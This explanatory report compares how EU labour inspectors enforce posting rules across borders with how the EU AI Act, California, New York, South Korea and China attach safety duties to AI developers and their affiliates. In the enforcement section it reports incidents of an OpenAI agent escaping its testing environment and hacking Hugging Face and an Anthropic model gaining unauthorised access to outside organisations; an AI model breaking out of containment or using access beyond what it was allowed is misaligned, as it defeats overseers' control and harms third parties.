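3. If the two still disagree, either can go to a committee of national officials, which has six months to reconcile them but cannot bind them.
4. The host state can then sue the home state before the EU Court of Justice, which Rennuy thinks governments will hardly ever do over certificates.

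The procedure relies on an institution admitting its own mistake, though it may never have looked at the facts. Rennuy cites a Eurofound survey of three posting conditions, which found that nine to thirteen member states, depending on the condition, did not check it before issuing a certificate. Cyprus cancelled Atlanco's certificates when France asked, but withdrawals are rare. No more than 1% of certificates for workers posted to Belgium are withdrawn each year.

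The Altun case, decided in February 2018, allowed host-state courts to disregard certificates in some circumstances. Belgian inspectors had investigated Absa, a construction company that had almost no workers of its own and subcontracted its work to Bulgarian companies. Those companies posted workers to Belgium and did hardly any business in Bulgaria. In November 2012 the Belgian authorities sent their evidence to the Bulgarian institution and asked it to review the certificates. Five months later it replied with a list of the certificates and a statement that the companies had met the conditions, but it didn't address the evidence.

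The Court of Justice held that if the issuer ignores such evidence, a host-state court may disregard the certificates when it finds fraud. The host-state court needs proof that the company did not meet the posting conditions and intended to evade them, and the accused must have a chance to answer.

In 2020 the judges made clear that this exception is narrow, in a case about the Spanish airline Vueling, which had posted flight crew to France with Spanish certificates. They held that a French court could disregard the certificates only if the French institution had promptly given its Spanish counterpart concrete evidence of fraud and asked for a review, and the Spanish institution had failed to carry one out within a reasonable time. Unless both conditions are met, a court cannot set a certificate aside, even with strong evidence of fraud. The exception doesn't cover honest mistakes, and inspectors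 cannot use it without persuading a court.

Rennuy proposes that the host state do some of the checking. He argues that a condition will be enforced only if the state in charge is both willing and able to monitor it. This would work better for some conditions than for others. An inspector in Antwerp can find out whether a worker has replaced another posted worker, but not how much business the employer does in Sofia. Giving the host state more power also risks two countries charging contributions for the same worker, which the certificate was meant to prevent.

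EU governments have preferred to tighten deadlines. A 2019 draft of the social security reform that the Council approved in September 2026 gave issuing institutions 30 working days to reconsider a contested certificate. Rennuy doubted that adding formal duties would help much, since an institution that ignored them would face little except pressure from its peers.

### A joint inspection at the port of Antwerp

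Authorities can avoid much of this correspondence by inspecting together. Mineva and Horodnic also describe one of the best-documented examples, the joint inspection of the Antwerp site where inspectors found only half the declared workers.

Belgian inspectors had visited a construction company at the port for several years because its labour was suspiciously cheap. A Dutch temporary agency supplied the workers, who were mostly Turkish, Bulgarian and Romanian. The workers thought they were the agency's employees, but the paperwork listed them as self-employed.

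During three workshops on cooperation between Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, the Belgian inspectorate suggested a joint operation. Its inspectors already knew their Dutch counterparts from a working group on fraudulent agencies. The Dutch inspectorate checked six of the workers and concluded that five were really employees. Officials from both countries then met in The Hague to agree on who could do what and when.

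In August 2014, eight Belgian inspectors went to the site with two Dutch observers and five interpreters. They shortened their questionnaire because it was too long to be practical, and interviewed only a few people in detail. At the same time, about nine Dutch officials, with computer specialists and a bailiff, searched the agency's head office in the Netherlands. They also visited the agency's accountant. The agency therefore had no time to adjust its records after hearing about the site visit.

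In December 2014 the agency agreed to hire all the self-employed workers. Most of them didn't want to switch, and officials had to hold a meeting to settle the matter. The Dutch authorities ordered the withdrawal of all 62 A1 certificates, corrected the workers' pension rights and made a tax correction of about €1.5 million for 2013 to 2015. But by early 2018 the Belgian authorities still had to bring the workers into the Belgian social security system, and most of the workers had long since moved to other builders or agencies.

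This case was favourable because the inspectors shared a language and already knew one another, and the home state was as keen as the host state to act. The Dutch inspectorate estimated that, apart from travel and interpreters, the inspection cost almost nothing more than an ordinary one. The method is harder to use when the employer is in Cyprus and the two inspectorates have never met.

### Collecting fines abroad

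A host state can fine a foreign employer, but the employer may have no assets there to seize. Under the Enforcement Directive, the host state can ask the employer's home state to collect an administrative fine. The home state keeps the money, which gives it some reason to help. It can refuse if the fine is below €350, and it must suspend collection while the employer contests the fine.

There seems to be no EU-wide figure for the share of these fines that authorities collect. Rennuy notes that little is known about national sanctions for breaking the posting conditions, and that authorities rarely detect breaches.

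EU law also limits the obvious alternatives. In Čepelnik, the Court stopped Austria from holding back a client's payment as security for a fine. In Maksimovic (2019), it rejected Austria's uncapped, per-worker fines for missing wage documents. A country can punish missing paperwork, but the fine must be proportionate to the offence.

Another of Mineva and Horodnic's cases was a fraud involving Polish workers in French food plants. Letterbox agencies in the United Kingdom and Cyprus hired them, which made it look as if they had several employers in different countries and could stay in the Polish social security system. The workers believed their employer was Polish. Dozens of French companies used the workers, and the unpaid contributions for one company alone came to more than €1.8 million.

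French police searched the main client's offices in October 2016. A year later, its manager, a French intermediary and three other people pleaded guilty to using undeclared workers. The French authorities did not pursue the foreign companies, which had been dissolved and had no representatives left to summon. The Polish institution withdrew the certificates, and the Polish employer was convicted and its company closed. The owner soon set up a new company with a similar name and purpose. Closing a letterbox company costs its owner very little, so only the penalties on the people in France who had used the workers mattered.

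### What the European Labour Authority has achieved

The EU created the European Labour Authority in 2019 partly to make inspections like the one in Antwerp routine. The agency supports "concerted" inspections, in which several countries check related cases on their own territory at the same time, and "joint" inspections, in which officials from one country take part in an inspection in another (EUR-Lex, *European Labour Authority*). It brings the authorities together and pays for interpreters, travel and similar expenses.

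| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-border inspections the agency supported | 5 (pilots) | 10 | 33 | 76 |
| Member states that took part | 3 | 11 | 25 | 26 |

The 33 inspections in 2022 found 1,762 infringements, an average of more than 50 each. Portugal Global's *European Labour Authority supports fair labour mobility* gives a higher total of 168 inspections between 2019 and 2023, covering more than 13,500 workers. Even by that count, five years of inspections reached only about one worker for every 190 posted in a single year. In 2023, 14 of the agency's 144 staff worked on inspections.

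The European Commission's *Evaluation of the European Labour Authority (ELA)* (2025), which covers the period up to mid-2023, found that joint inspections were one of the agency's most effective activities. The Commission thought governments had not used the inspections to their full potential, and that their success depended on how actively governments took part before, during and after each visit. Most of the people the Commission consulted thought the agency was worth its cost, but the Commission could not assess this properly because the agency had no adequate monitoring system. It asked the agency to start measuring results such as how many workers got their money, which a count of infringements doesn't show.

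The European Labour Authority can suggest an inspection but cannot start one itself, a limit that the European Parliamentary Research Service listed among the agency's persistent problems in an August 2026 briefing, *Strengthening the European Labour Authority*. Governments have to agree to the inspection and carry it out, and a home state that gains from lax certificates has a reason to decline.

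Mediation has the same weakness. By the end of 2023, governments had brought only four disputes to the agency, mostly about social security, partly because it put inspections and information campaigns first and mediation was fully running only from late 2022. Three of the disputes ended early because the other government refused to take part, and the fourth produced a non-binding opinion. A government that is content with its own certificates has little to gain from taking part.

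The restrictions on data may matter more for letterbox companies. The law that set up the agency has no detailed rules on its use of personal data, and national authorities are reluctant to share their data. As a result, the agency could not analyse individual companies or alert governments to suspicious ones. An EU agency should be better placed than any national inspectorate to notice when an owner closes a company in one country and opens a similar one in another.

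### The Fair Labour Mobility package

Unions read the evaluation as proof that the agency needs more power. In *EU labour authority needs more powers, says Commission*, ETUC stressed that the agency lacked the means to stop employers from exploiting cross-border workers. Participants at a European Commission stakeholder meeting in September 2025 also called for it to have more powers to organise joint inspections. Employers, in their joint input to the Commission published by BusinessEurope (2025), wanted the coming reform to simplify procedures and help firms fill vacancies. They saw the agency's task as supporting "fair and effective" mobility.

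The package the Commission proposed on 15 September 2026 offers something to both sides. One of its regulations would strengthen the agency. The Commission's evaluation had suggested clearer powers to handle personal data, a stronger right to ask governments to cooperate in inspections, and a better-defined role for workers from outside the EU. Another regulation would create a European Social Security Pass to let inspectors verify documents in real time. The A1 certificate would go digital first, one year after the regulation takes effect, according to EUbusiness. The European Parliament and the Council must still agree on the proposals.

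The digital certificate should help with forgeries and with certificates that an employer claims to have but cannot produce, as happened at Flamanville. An inspector would no longer have to write to Cyprus and wait for a reply. But it would confirm only that an institution had issued the certificate, and institutions had issued the certificates in the Altun case too. Unless institutions check employers more thoroughly before issuing certificates, a faster system will also let letterbox companies get them sooner.

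The Commission estimates that the whole package will bring €6 billion in benefits by 2040. That figure includes faster recognition of qualifications and savings on administration as well as less fraud, so it is a poor measure of how much enforcement would improve.

Cremers, who follows the agency as an independent expert for the European Parliament, argued before the package came out that the agency should look for patterns of abuse, because working case by case cannot deal with systematic fraud. He also called for EU-wide sanctions and a stronger legal status for evidence that authorities gather jointly. National law currently determines how far a court can rely on foreign inspectors' findings, so evidence from a well-run joint inspection can still be hard to use in court.

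## What ties an AI developer to a country's safety rules

The labour rules that firms found hardest to escape applied according to where the work was done. The European Union's AI Act is similar in that its duties depend on whether a model reaches the EU market, regardless of where the developer has its headquarters or data centres. California and New York instead base their rules on whether a company has trained a very large model. What a rule is based on also affects which company in a group must answer to the regulator.

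### Which facts count under Article 2

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates models and systems separately. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, can perform many different tasks. A system is a product that runs on a model, such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test for serious risks and report incidents. Article 2 lists the main facts that bring a company under the Act.

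| Fact in Article 2 | Who it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a model or system on the EU market | Providers anywhere in the world | A US developer sells access to its model to a French bank |
| Putting a system into service in the EU | Providers anywhere in the world | A Japanese firm supplies a diagnostic tool directly to a Dutch hospital for its first use |
| Being in the EU | Organisations that use a system in their work | A German insurer uses a tool to assess customers |
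| Use of a system's output in the EU | Providers and professional users outside the EU | An Indian firm ranks job applicants for a Spanish employer |

Recital 22, in the Act's preamble, explains the output rule in the last row as a way to prevent circumvention. In its example, an EU company hires a foreign contractor to do a job with a high-risk AI system. The contractor runs the system abroad on data from the EU and sends back only the results. Without the output rule, the company could avoid the Act by outsourcing the job. The recital refers to output "intended" for use in the EU, while Article 2 covers any output used there. A court that followed the recital might excuse a foreign firm whose results reached the EU by accident.

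However, the output rule covers systems, not models. If a Canadian consultancy uses a powerful model to write reports for a Belgian client, the consultancy may come under the Act, but that use alone does not place the safety duties on the model's developer. Those duties depend on the first row, and therefore on what counts as placing a model on the market.

### Placing a model on the market

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the most detailed answer. The Commission bases its enforcement of the EU AI Act on them, although they do not bind developers and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

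A developer places a model on the EU market when it first supplies the model there as part of a commercial activity, even for free. It can do so through a programming interface, a download, a cloud service, a chatbot or a phone app. The location of the servers is not a criterion, so a developer that hosts its model in Texas and sells access in France has placed it on the EU market. Internal use can also count if it is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

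The size of the model determines the duties. The guidelines use the amount of computation in training, measured in arithmetic operations.

- Above 10²³ operations, a model that can generate language, or images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose. Its provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.
- Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

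A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the second threshold, which can be before training starts. It can argue that the model is less capable than the threshold suggests, but it cannot avoid the classification by pointing to its safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk, which is useful because the number of operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The count includes the operations used for fine-tuning and for generating private training data, but not those used to train an older model from which the new one learns.

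### Which company is the provider

The provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark.

| Situation | Provider of the model |
|---|---|
| Company A develops a model and places it on the EU market | A |
| B develops a model on behalf of A, and A places it on the market | A |
| A uploads its model to an online repository run by C | A |
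| A supplies its model to a firm in the EU, which builds it into a product | A |
| A supplies its model to a firm outside the EU, which sells a product with it in the EU | A, unless A has clearly excluded the EU |
| A has clearly excluded the EU, and another firm sells a product with the model there | The other firm |

The guidelines have no separate rule for affiliates. Suppose an American company trains a model and licenses it to an Irish sister company, which sells it across Europe. This case resembles the fourth row, and the American company is the provider. If the Irish company had instead commissioned the training and sold the model under its own name, the case would resemble the second row, and the Irish company would be the provider. A contract between two companies with the same owner may therefore determine which one is the provider.

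In AFMB, the case about Dutch hauliers and their Cypriot intermediary, the Court of Justice looked past a contract of that kind to the company that directed the drivers and bore their cost. The guidelines contain only a hint of such a control test, in a footnote that lists control over the weights as a possible factor in deciding who modified a model.

The AI Office does have one rule for whole corporate groups. It comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments published on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The AI Office has authority over a system that runs on a general-purpose model if the companies behind the system and the model belong to the same group, with some exceptions, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains. Previously, both had to come from the same provider. A group therefore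 cannot move its chatbot to a national regulator merely by putting it in a separate company. The amendment does not change the definition of a provider.

### When a developer excludes the EU

The last two rows of the table cover a foreign developer that does not itself sell in Europe. The Commission starts from the principle that every general-purpose model used in the EU should comply with the Act. If a Brazilian software firm builds an American model into its product and sells the product in Portugal, the model counts as placed on the EU market, and the American developer is its provider.

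The developer can prevent this by excluding distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must also cover products that contain the model. If the Brazilian firm sells in Portugal anyway, it becomes the provider. For a model with systemic risk, the firm would have to evaluate and secure a model it did not train, perhaps without access to the weights or training records.

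This gives the Brazilian firm a strong reason to choose another model, much as chain liability gives a builder a reason to choose its subcontractors carefully. But if the firm uses the model anyway, the duties fall on a company that may be unable to perform them. The guidelines also don't give an example of a clause that is clear enough, or cover what happens if a developer bans European use in its licence and then ignores customers who break the ban.

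Under the guidelines, a company can also become a provider by modifying another company's model, if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the modification would have to take more than 2 × 10²⁵. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The Commission accepted that few modifications currently reach the threshold, so the original developer usually remains responsible for a modified model.

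### The authorised representative

A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, in writing, before it places a general-purpose model on the EU market. Article 54 exempts providers of free and open-source models, unless the model poses systemic risk.

The representative checks that the provider has prepared its documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers requests from the AI Office. The AI Office can address the representative as well as, or instead of, the provider. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why.

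When the letterbox agencies in the food-plant fraud dissolved, French prosecutors had nobody to summon. The duty to appoint a representative is meant to avoid that problem. But the representative can be a small service firm that holds none of the developer's assets, and Article 101 allows the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models but not their representatives.

### What the AI Office can do

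The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office can enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model, require changes and order a model off the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that these powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters, and that a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) sets out detailed procedures, several of which matter for a company that has divided its business.

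- The Commission can ask for the weights, the source code and access to the servers that host the model. The provider must make sure that no technical or other constraint seriously hinders the evaluation. It would therefore have trouble arguing that the servers belong to an affiliate.
- In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It needs initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage.
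- The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts the clock, up to a normal maximum of ten years.

A Belgian inspector who wants a Cypriot employer's payroll has to ask the Cypriot authorities, but the AI Office can ask an AI developer for information directly and does not have to accept a certificate from the developer's home country.

The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million, and one with €20 million up to €15 million. Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover and does not specify whether that includes its affiliates' turnover. In EU competition law, a parent and the subsidiaries it controls usually count as one business, and the Commission could argue for the same approach here. If the courts rejected that argument, a group could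 cut its maximum fine by making a small affiliate the provider.

Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit of the European Commission's AI Office that evaluates models had 36 people in late July. In *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Pisonero Hernández cites a parliamentary answer by Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner in charge, that put the Office's staff at more than 140, with over 40 in the AI safety unit. The two figures for the unit may come from different dates or ways of counting. Either is small for the job, but the AI Office has far fewer companies to watch than a labour inspectorate does.

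It also has help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with providers.

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice that the Commission endorsed in 2025. Most leading Western developers signed it, but Meta did not (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*). Under the guidelines, non-signatories may face more requests for information. Bertuzzi also quoted the Irish MEP Michael McNamara, who feared that the US government would treat enforcement as an attack on American business.

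### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler thought the AI Office now expected providers to have prepared their documents and appointed a representative. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers, so it has first-hand knowledge of the requests but also a commercial interest in that message. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the topics were cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that Virkkunen did not name the companies.

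In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were under investigation. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office requested information from both companies after it found that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the requests covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

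These cases raised a dispute about whether the Act applied. The incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply at that stage. An unnamed Commission official replied that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing but could if a model escaped and affected the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

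Scannell's reading fits the wording better, since a model that breaks out of a test has not been supplied to anyone. The Commission has another argument if the developer later sells the same model in the EU. Its guidelines treat a model's life as starting with the main training run and require providers to manage serious risks throughout. But that argument does not apply to a model that the developer never sells in the EU, and the Court of Justice has not ruled on either point.

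In November the Commission asked both companies for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns on AI risks. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups urged the EU to go on to evaluations, market removal and fines. The groups pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU needs its own means of checking their figures for computation and test results. Posting declarations had the same weakness until inspectors went to the site.

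### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers a "frontier developer", a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and the count includes the developer's later fine-tuning.

A frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. It must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. They must summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

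A developer is large if it "together with its affiliates" had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A group therefore cannot avoid the stricter duties by putting training in a company with no income. If a sister company sells $2 billion of subscriptions, the training company is still large. Selling the model does not make the sister company a frontier developer, so the duties stay with the company that trained it.

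This trigger covers some models that the EU's does not. A developer that trains a huge model and uses it only internally is already a frontier developer in California, but may not have placed anything on the market in the EU. The definition also has no geographical condition, so it could cover a company that trains its models abroad, although courts might limit how far California can regulate activity outside the state.

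New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature originally passed it in 2025, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation for training frontier models. It applied to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law, including the $500 million revenue test, which counts affiliates' revenue.

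The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

A spending test and a revenue test cover different companies. A new company with rich investors and few customers could spend more than $100 million on computation long before it earned $500 million in revenue. Revenue is easier to check, since most companies already have audited accounts.

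### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's law, it can apply to developers based in other countries. It covers activity abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Its safety duties apply to systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and meet further criteria.

A foreign company with no address or office in South Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any of three thresholds set by government decree: annual revenue of 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million), AI service revenue of 10 billion won, or an average of a million daily users in Korea. If the representative breaks its duties under the law, the law treats the company as having broken them.

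The maximum administrative fine under the Korean law is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. Paying the fine would cost a company much less than complying, though a company that ignored the law might still worry about its reputation or its other business in Korea.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers such services to the public in mainland China. Companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the Chinese public are exempt. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules address content more than catastrophic accidents.

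A provider in China that breaks the rules risks warnings, orders to correct the problem and suspension of its service. If a service from abroad breaks them, the internet regulator can have other bodies take technical measures, which in practice means blocking it. Blocking does not require the regulator to find the right company in a group or collect money from it, but it works only because China already controls which foreign websites people can reach.

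### Federal bills in the United States

Congress could override the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year block on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for federal legislation to replace many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies must follow California's rules unless a court or Congress sets them aside.

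The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. It would bar them from deploying a system in interstate or foreign commerce unless they took part, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day for violations. The bill defines developers to include companies that own or substantially modify a system, as well as those that build it, which would make it harder for a corporate group to avoid the law by separating ownership of a model from its training.

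| Law | Triggering fact | Responsible entity | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market, with safety duties normally above 10²⁵ operations | The provider, wherever it is, with a representative in the EU as a contact | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; removal from the market |
| California, SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with stricter duties above $500 million in group revenue | The company that trained the model | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
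| New York, RAISE Act (due January 2027) | Training a frontier model, with a $500 million revenue test that counts affiliates | The company that trained the model | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Activity that affects the Korean market or users, with safety duties from 10²⁶ operations | The AI company, through a domestic representative if it is large and has no Korean office | Up to 30 million won |
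| China, Interim Measures | Offering generative AI services to the public in mainland China | The company that provides the service | Correction orders, suspension, blocking of foreign services |
| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025 bill) | Deploying a system above 10²⁶ operations in interstate or foreign commerce | The company that builds, owns or substantially modifies the system | At least $1 million a day |

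## Moving training, hosting or deployment to another company

When an AI group moves its training or servers, rules based on where a model is sold still apply, but rules based on the training itself may not. No court seems to have ruled yet on a safety duty that an AI group shifted to an affiliate, so some of the best evidence comes from copyright and privacy cases.

### Training abroad

A developer avoids few safety duties by training abroad, because the EU's and California's rules do not depend on where a model is trained. Even New York's law, which requires some link to the state, covers a developer that trains elsewhere but sells to New Yorkers.

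A country does lose control over the training itself. Copyright law, for example, often covers only copying that happens inside the country. The photo agency Getty Images sued the London company Stability AI, saying it had copied millions of Getty's photographs to train Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from text. Stability's witnesses testified that nobody had downloaded training datasets onto computers or servers in the UK, according to the law firm Milbank. Getty dropped the claim shortly before closing speeches, and the High Court's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) records that Getty acknowledged having no evidence of training in the UK. The court therefore never decided whether the training was lawful, and the judge had a later order say so, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*.

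Getty's second argument concerned goods made abroad. UK law restricts importing an "infringing copy", which includes an article that would have infringed copyright if someone had made it in the UK. Getty said the model's weights were such an article. The judge disagreed, because the weights do not contain copies of the photographs. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", a question she thought could have "far-reaching ramifications" for AI models, Tobitt (2025) reports. Getty was due to argue its case in the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

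Even if Getty wins, the ruling might not cover all of Stability's business. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, points out that only the downloadable version of the model brings the weights into the UK. People who use the web version send requests to servers abroad, so that version would presumably not infringe, and Stability would have a "work-around". An import rule can cover a model trained abroad only if the model itself enters the country.

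EU lawmakers tried to stop developers from avoiding copyright rules by training abroad. Recital 106 of the AI Act says that any provider placing a general-purpose model on the EU market should have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, wherever the training took place. The stated reason is that no provider should gain an advantage in Europe by applying lower copyright standards. But the binding article requires only a policy "to comply with Union law on copyright". *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) notes that it is still an open question whether EU copyright law covers training outside the EU. If it doesn't, a developer that trains in another country could argue that its policy need not cover that training.

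Legal claims about a model's output avoid this problem. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that in November 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested Google could be liable when Gemini's answers infringe copyright. Users in Europe receive those answers in Europe, wherever Google trained the model.

### Hosting abroad

The AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to protect the model and its "physical infrastructure" against attack, so the provider is responsible for securing the servers even if an affiliate in Malaysia owns them. The Act does not give the company that runs the servers a separate role.

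In *Rivera et al v. Google, Inc* (2017), two Illinois residents sued Google under a state privacy law that requires companies to get written consent before they collect scans of people's faces. They said that Google had made face templates from photographs that phones in Illinois uploaded automatically. Google replied that the law applies only in Illinois and that the residents had not said where the scanning took place. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois refused to dismiss the case. The judge agreed that the law stops at the state border, but said that scanning elsewhere "would not necessarily be dispositive". The test was whether the events took place "primarily and substantially" in Illinois, which also depends on where the people live, where the harm occurs and where the two sides communicate.

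The judge wanted more facts before deciding the question and never ruled on it. Google won in December 2018 because the plaintiffs had not shown a concrete injury, as Perkins Coie's *Google Defeats Biometric Privacy Lawsuit on Article III Standing Grounds* explains.

Companies did better in later cases under the same law, which concerned a research dataset that IBM had built from photographs on Flickr. Microsoft and Amazon won before trial in 2022, and Google did in 2024, because the events had not happened mainly in Illinois. Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* reports that the companies had no direct dealings with the people in the photographs. The court in Microsoft's case added that storing the dataset on an Illinois server would not have changed the result.

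Direct contact with people in the state seems to have mattered more than the location of a server, which did not decide either group of cases. An AI company that sells a chatbot to Illinois residents looks more like Google in the first case, while one that only trained on their photographs looks more like Microsoft.

The EU's rule on output covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, but a company can put something between the system and the EU customer. Yew and colleagues describe two ways this could happen.

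- **A person in between.** A system abroad assesses a case, a person abroad reads the assessment, and only that person's decision goes to the EU.
- **Ordinary software in between.** A foreign AI system labels the speech and images in a video. A simple program that follows fixed rules then merges the labels into one tag, and only the tag goes to a search service in the EU.

The drafters foresaw part of this, since Recital 22 describes outsourcing work to a foreign contractor. The company could still argue that its customer received a human decision or the result of ordinary software. That argument looks weak if the person abroad approves nearly everything the system recommends, but a regulator would have to show that this was happening, and the records would be abroad.

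### Selling through another company

For general-purpose models, the duties usually stay with the original developer, even when another firm resells the model.

Duties for AI systems pass to another company more easily. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, if it puts its name on the system, substantially modifies it, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use. The original provider is then no longer responsible for that system, but it normally has to cooperate with the new provider.

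Yew and colleagues expect firms on both sides to use this rule. A provider has a reason to describe the purpose of its system narrowly, so that a customer who does more with it takes over the duties. The customer has a reason to adapt the system with written instructions instead of retraining it, so that nobody can call the change "substantial". Each could then claim the other is responsible. Yew and colleagues compare this to data protection law, where Microsoft argued that schools were responsible for telling students how Microsoft used their data.

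Chain liability makes a second company responsible alongside the first, whereas Article 25 replaces the responsible company with another, which may know much less about the system.

In California, a reseller does not take over the developer's duties. But a developer must publish a report when it "deploys" a new model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that this means making the model available to a third party. The definition does not mention affiliates. If a sister company counts as a third party, the report is due when the training company hands over the model. If it doesn't, the training company could argue that only its sister, which isn't a frontier developer, deployed the model.

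A developer can also let a partner publish the model. The first versions of Stable Diffusion appeared on the web pages of CompVis, a German university research group that had trained them on computing power from Stability. Getty argued that Stability was responsible for this release, citing messages in which its chief executive called the model "our" model and discussed when "we" would release it. The judge read this as the language of collaborators and held that paying for the computing power did not make Stability directly liable, and that even commissioning the work would not have. Getty had ruled out arguing that Stability and CompVis were jointly liable, which might have been the better argument.

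The AI Act is stricter about commissioning, but only if the company that commissioned the model also markets it under its own name. If a research group publishes the model under the group's name, the group is probably the provider, even if it has little money. Stability did accept responsibility for the versions it offered through its own website.

### Staying under a threshold

Because of the affiliate clause in California's revenue test, a group cannot escape the test by splitting up unless it also gives up control.

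The computation test has no such clause. Under California's law, it depends on how much computation a "person" used to train a model. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, and a sister company continues with another 8 × 10²⁵. The total of 1.6 × 10²⁶ is above the threshold of 10²⁶, but neither company has reached it alone. The state could argue that the parent "initiated" the whole run, or that the second company was completing the first one's work. No court has heard either argument.

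The EU counts training compute per model. The European Commission's guidelines treat later development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle, so work that a sister company does on the provider's orders should count. To avoid this, the companies would have to show that they worked independently, which is hard if the same parent approved both budgets.

Yew and colleagues describe ways to stay under the EU's training compute threshold without involving another company. A developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, because the compute used to train the large model does not count towards the small model's total. It can also spread training over many devices in different places, which makes the total hard to measure and gives the developer an excuse for not knowing it.

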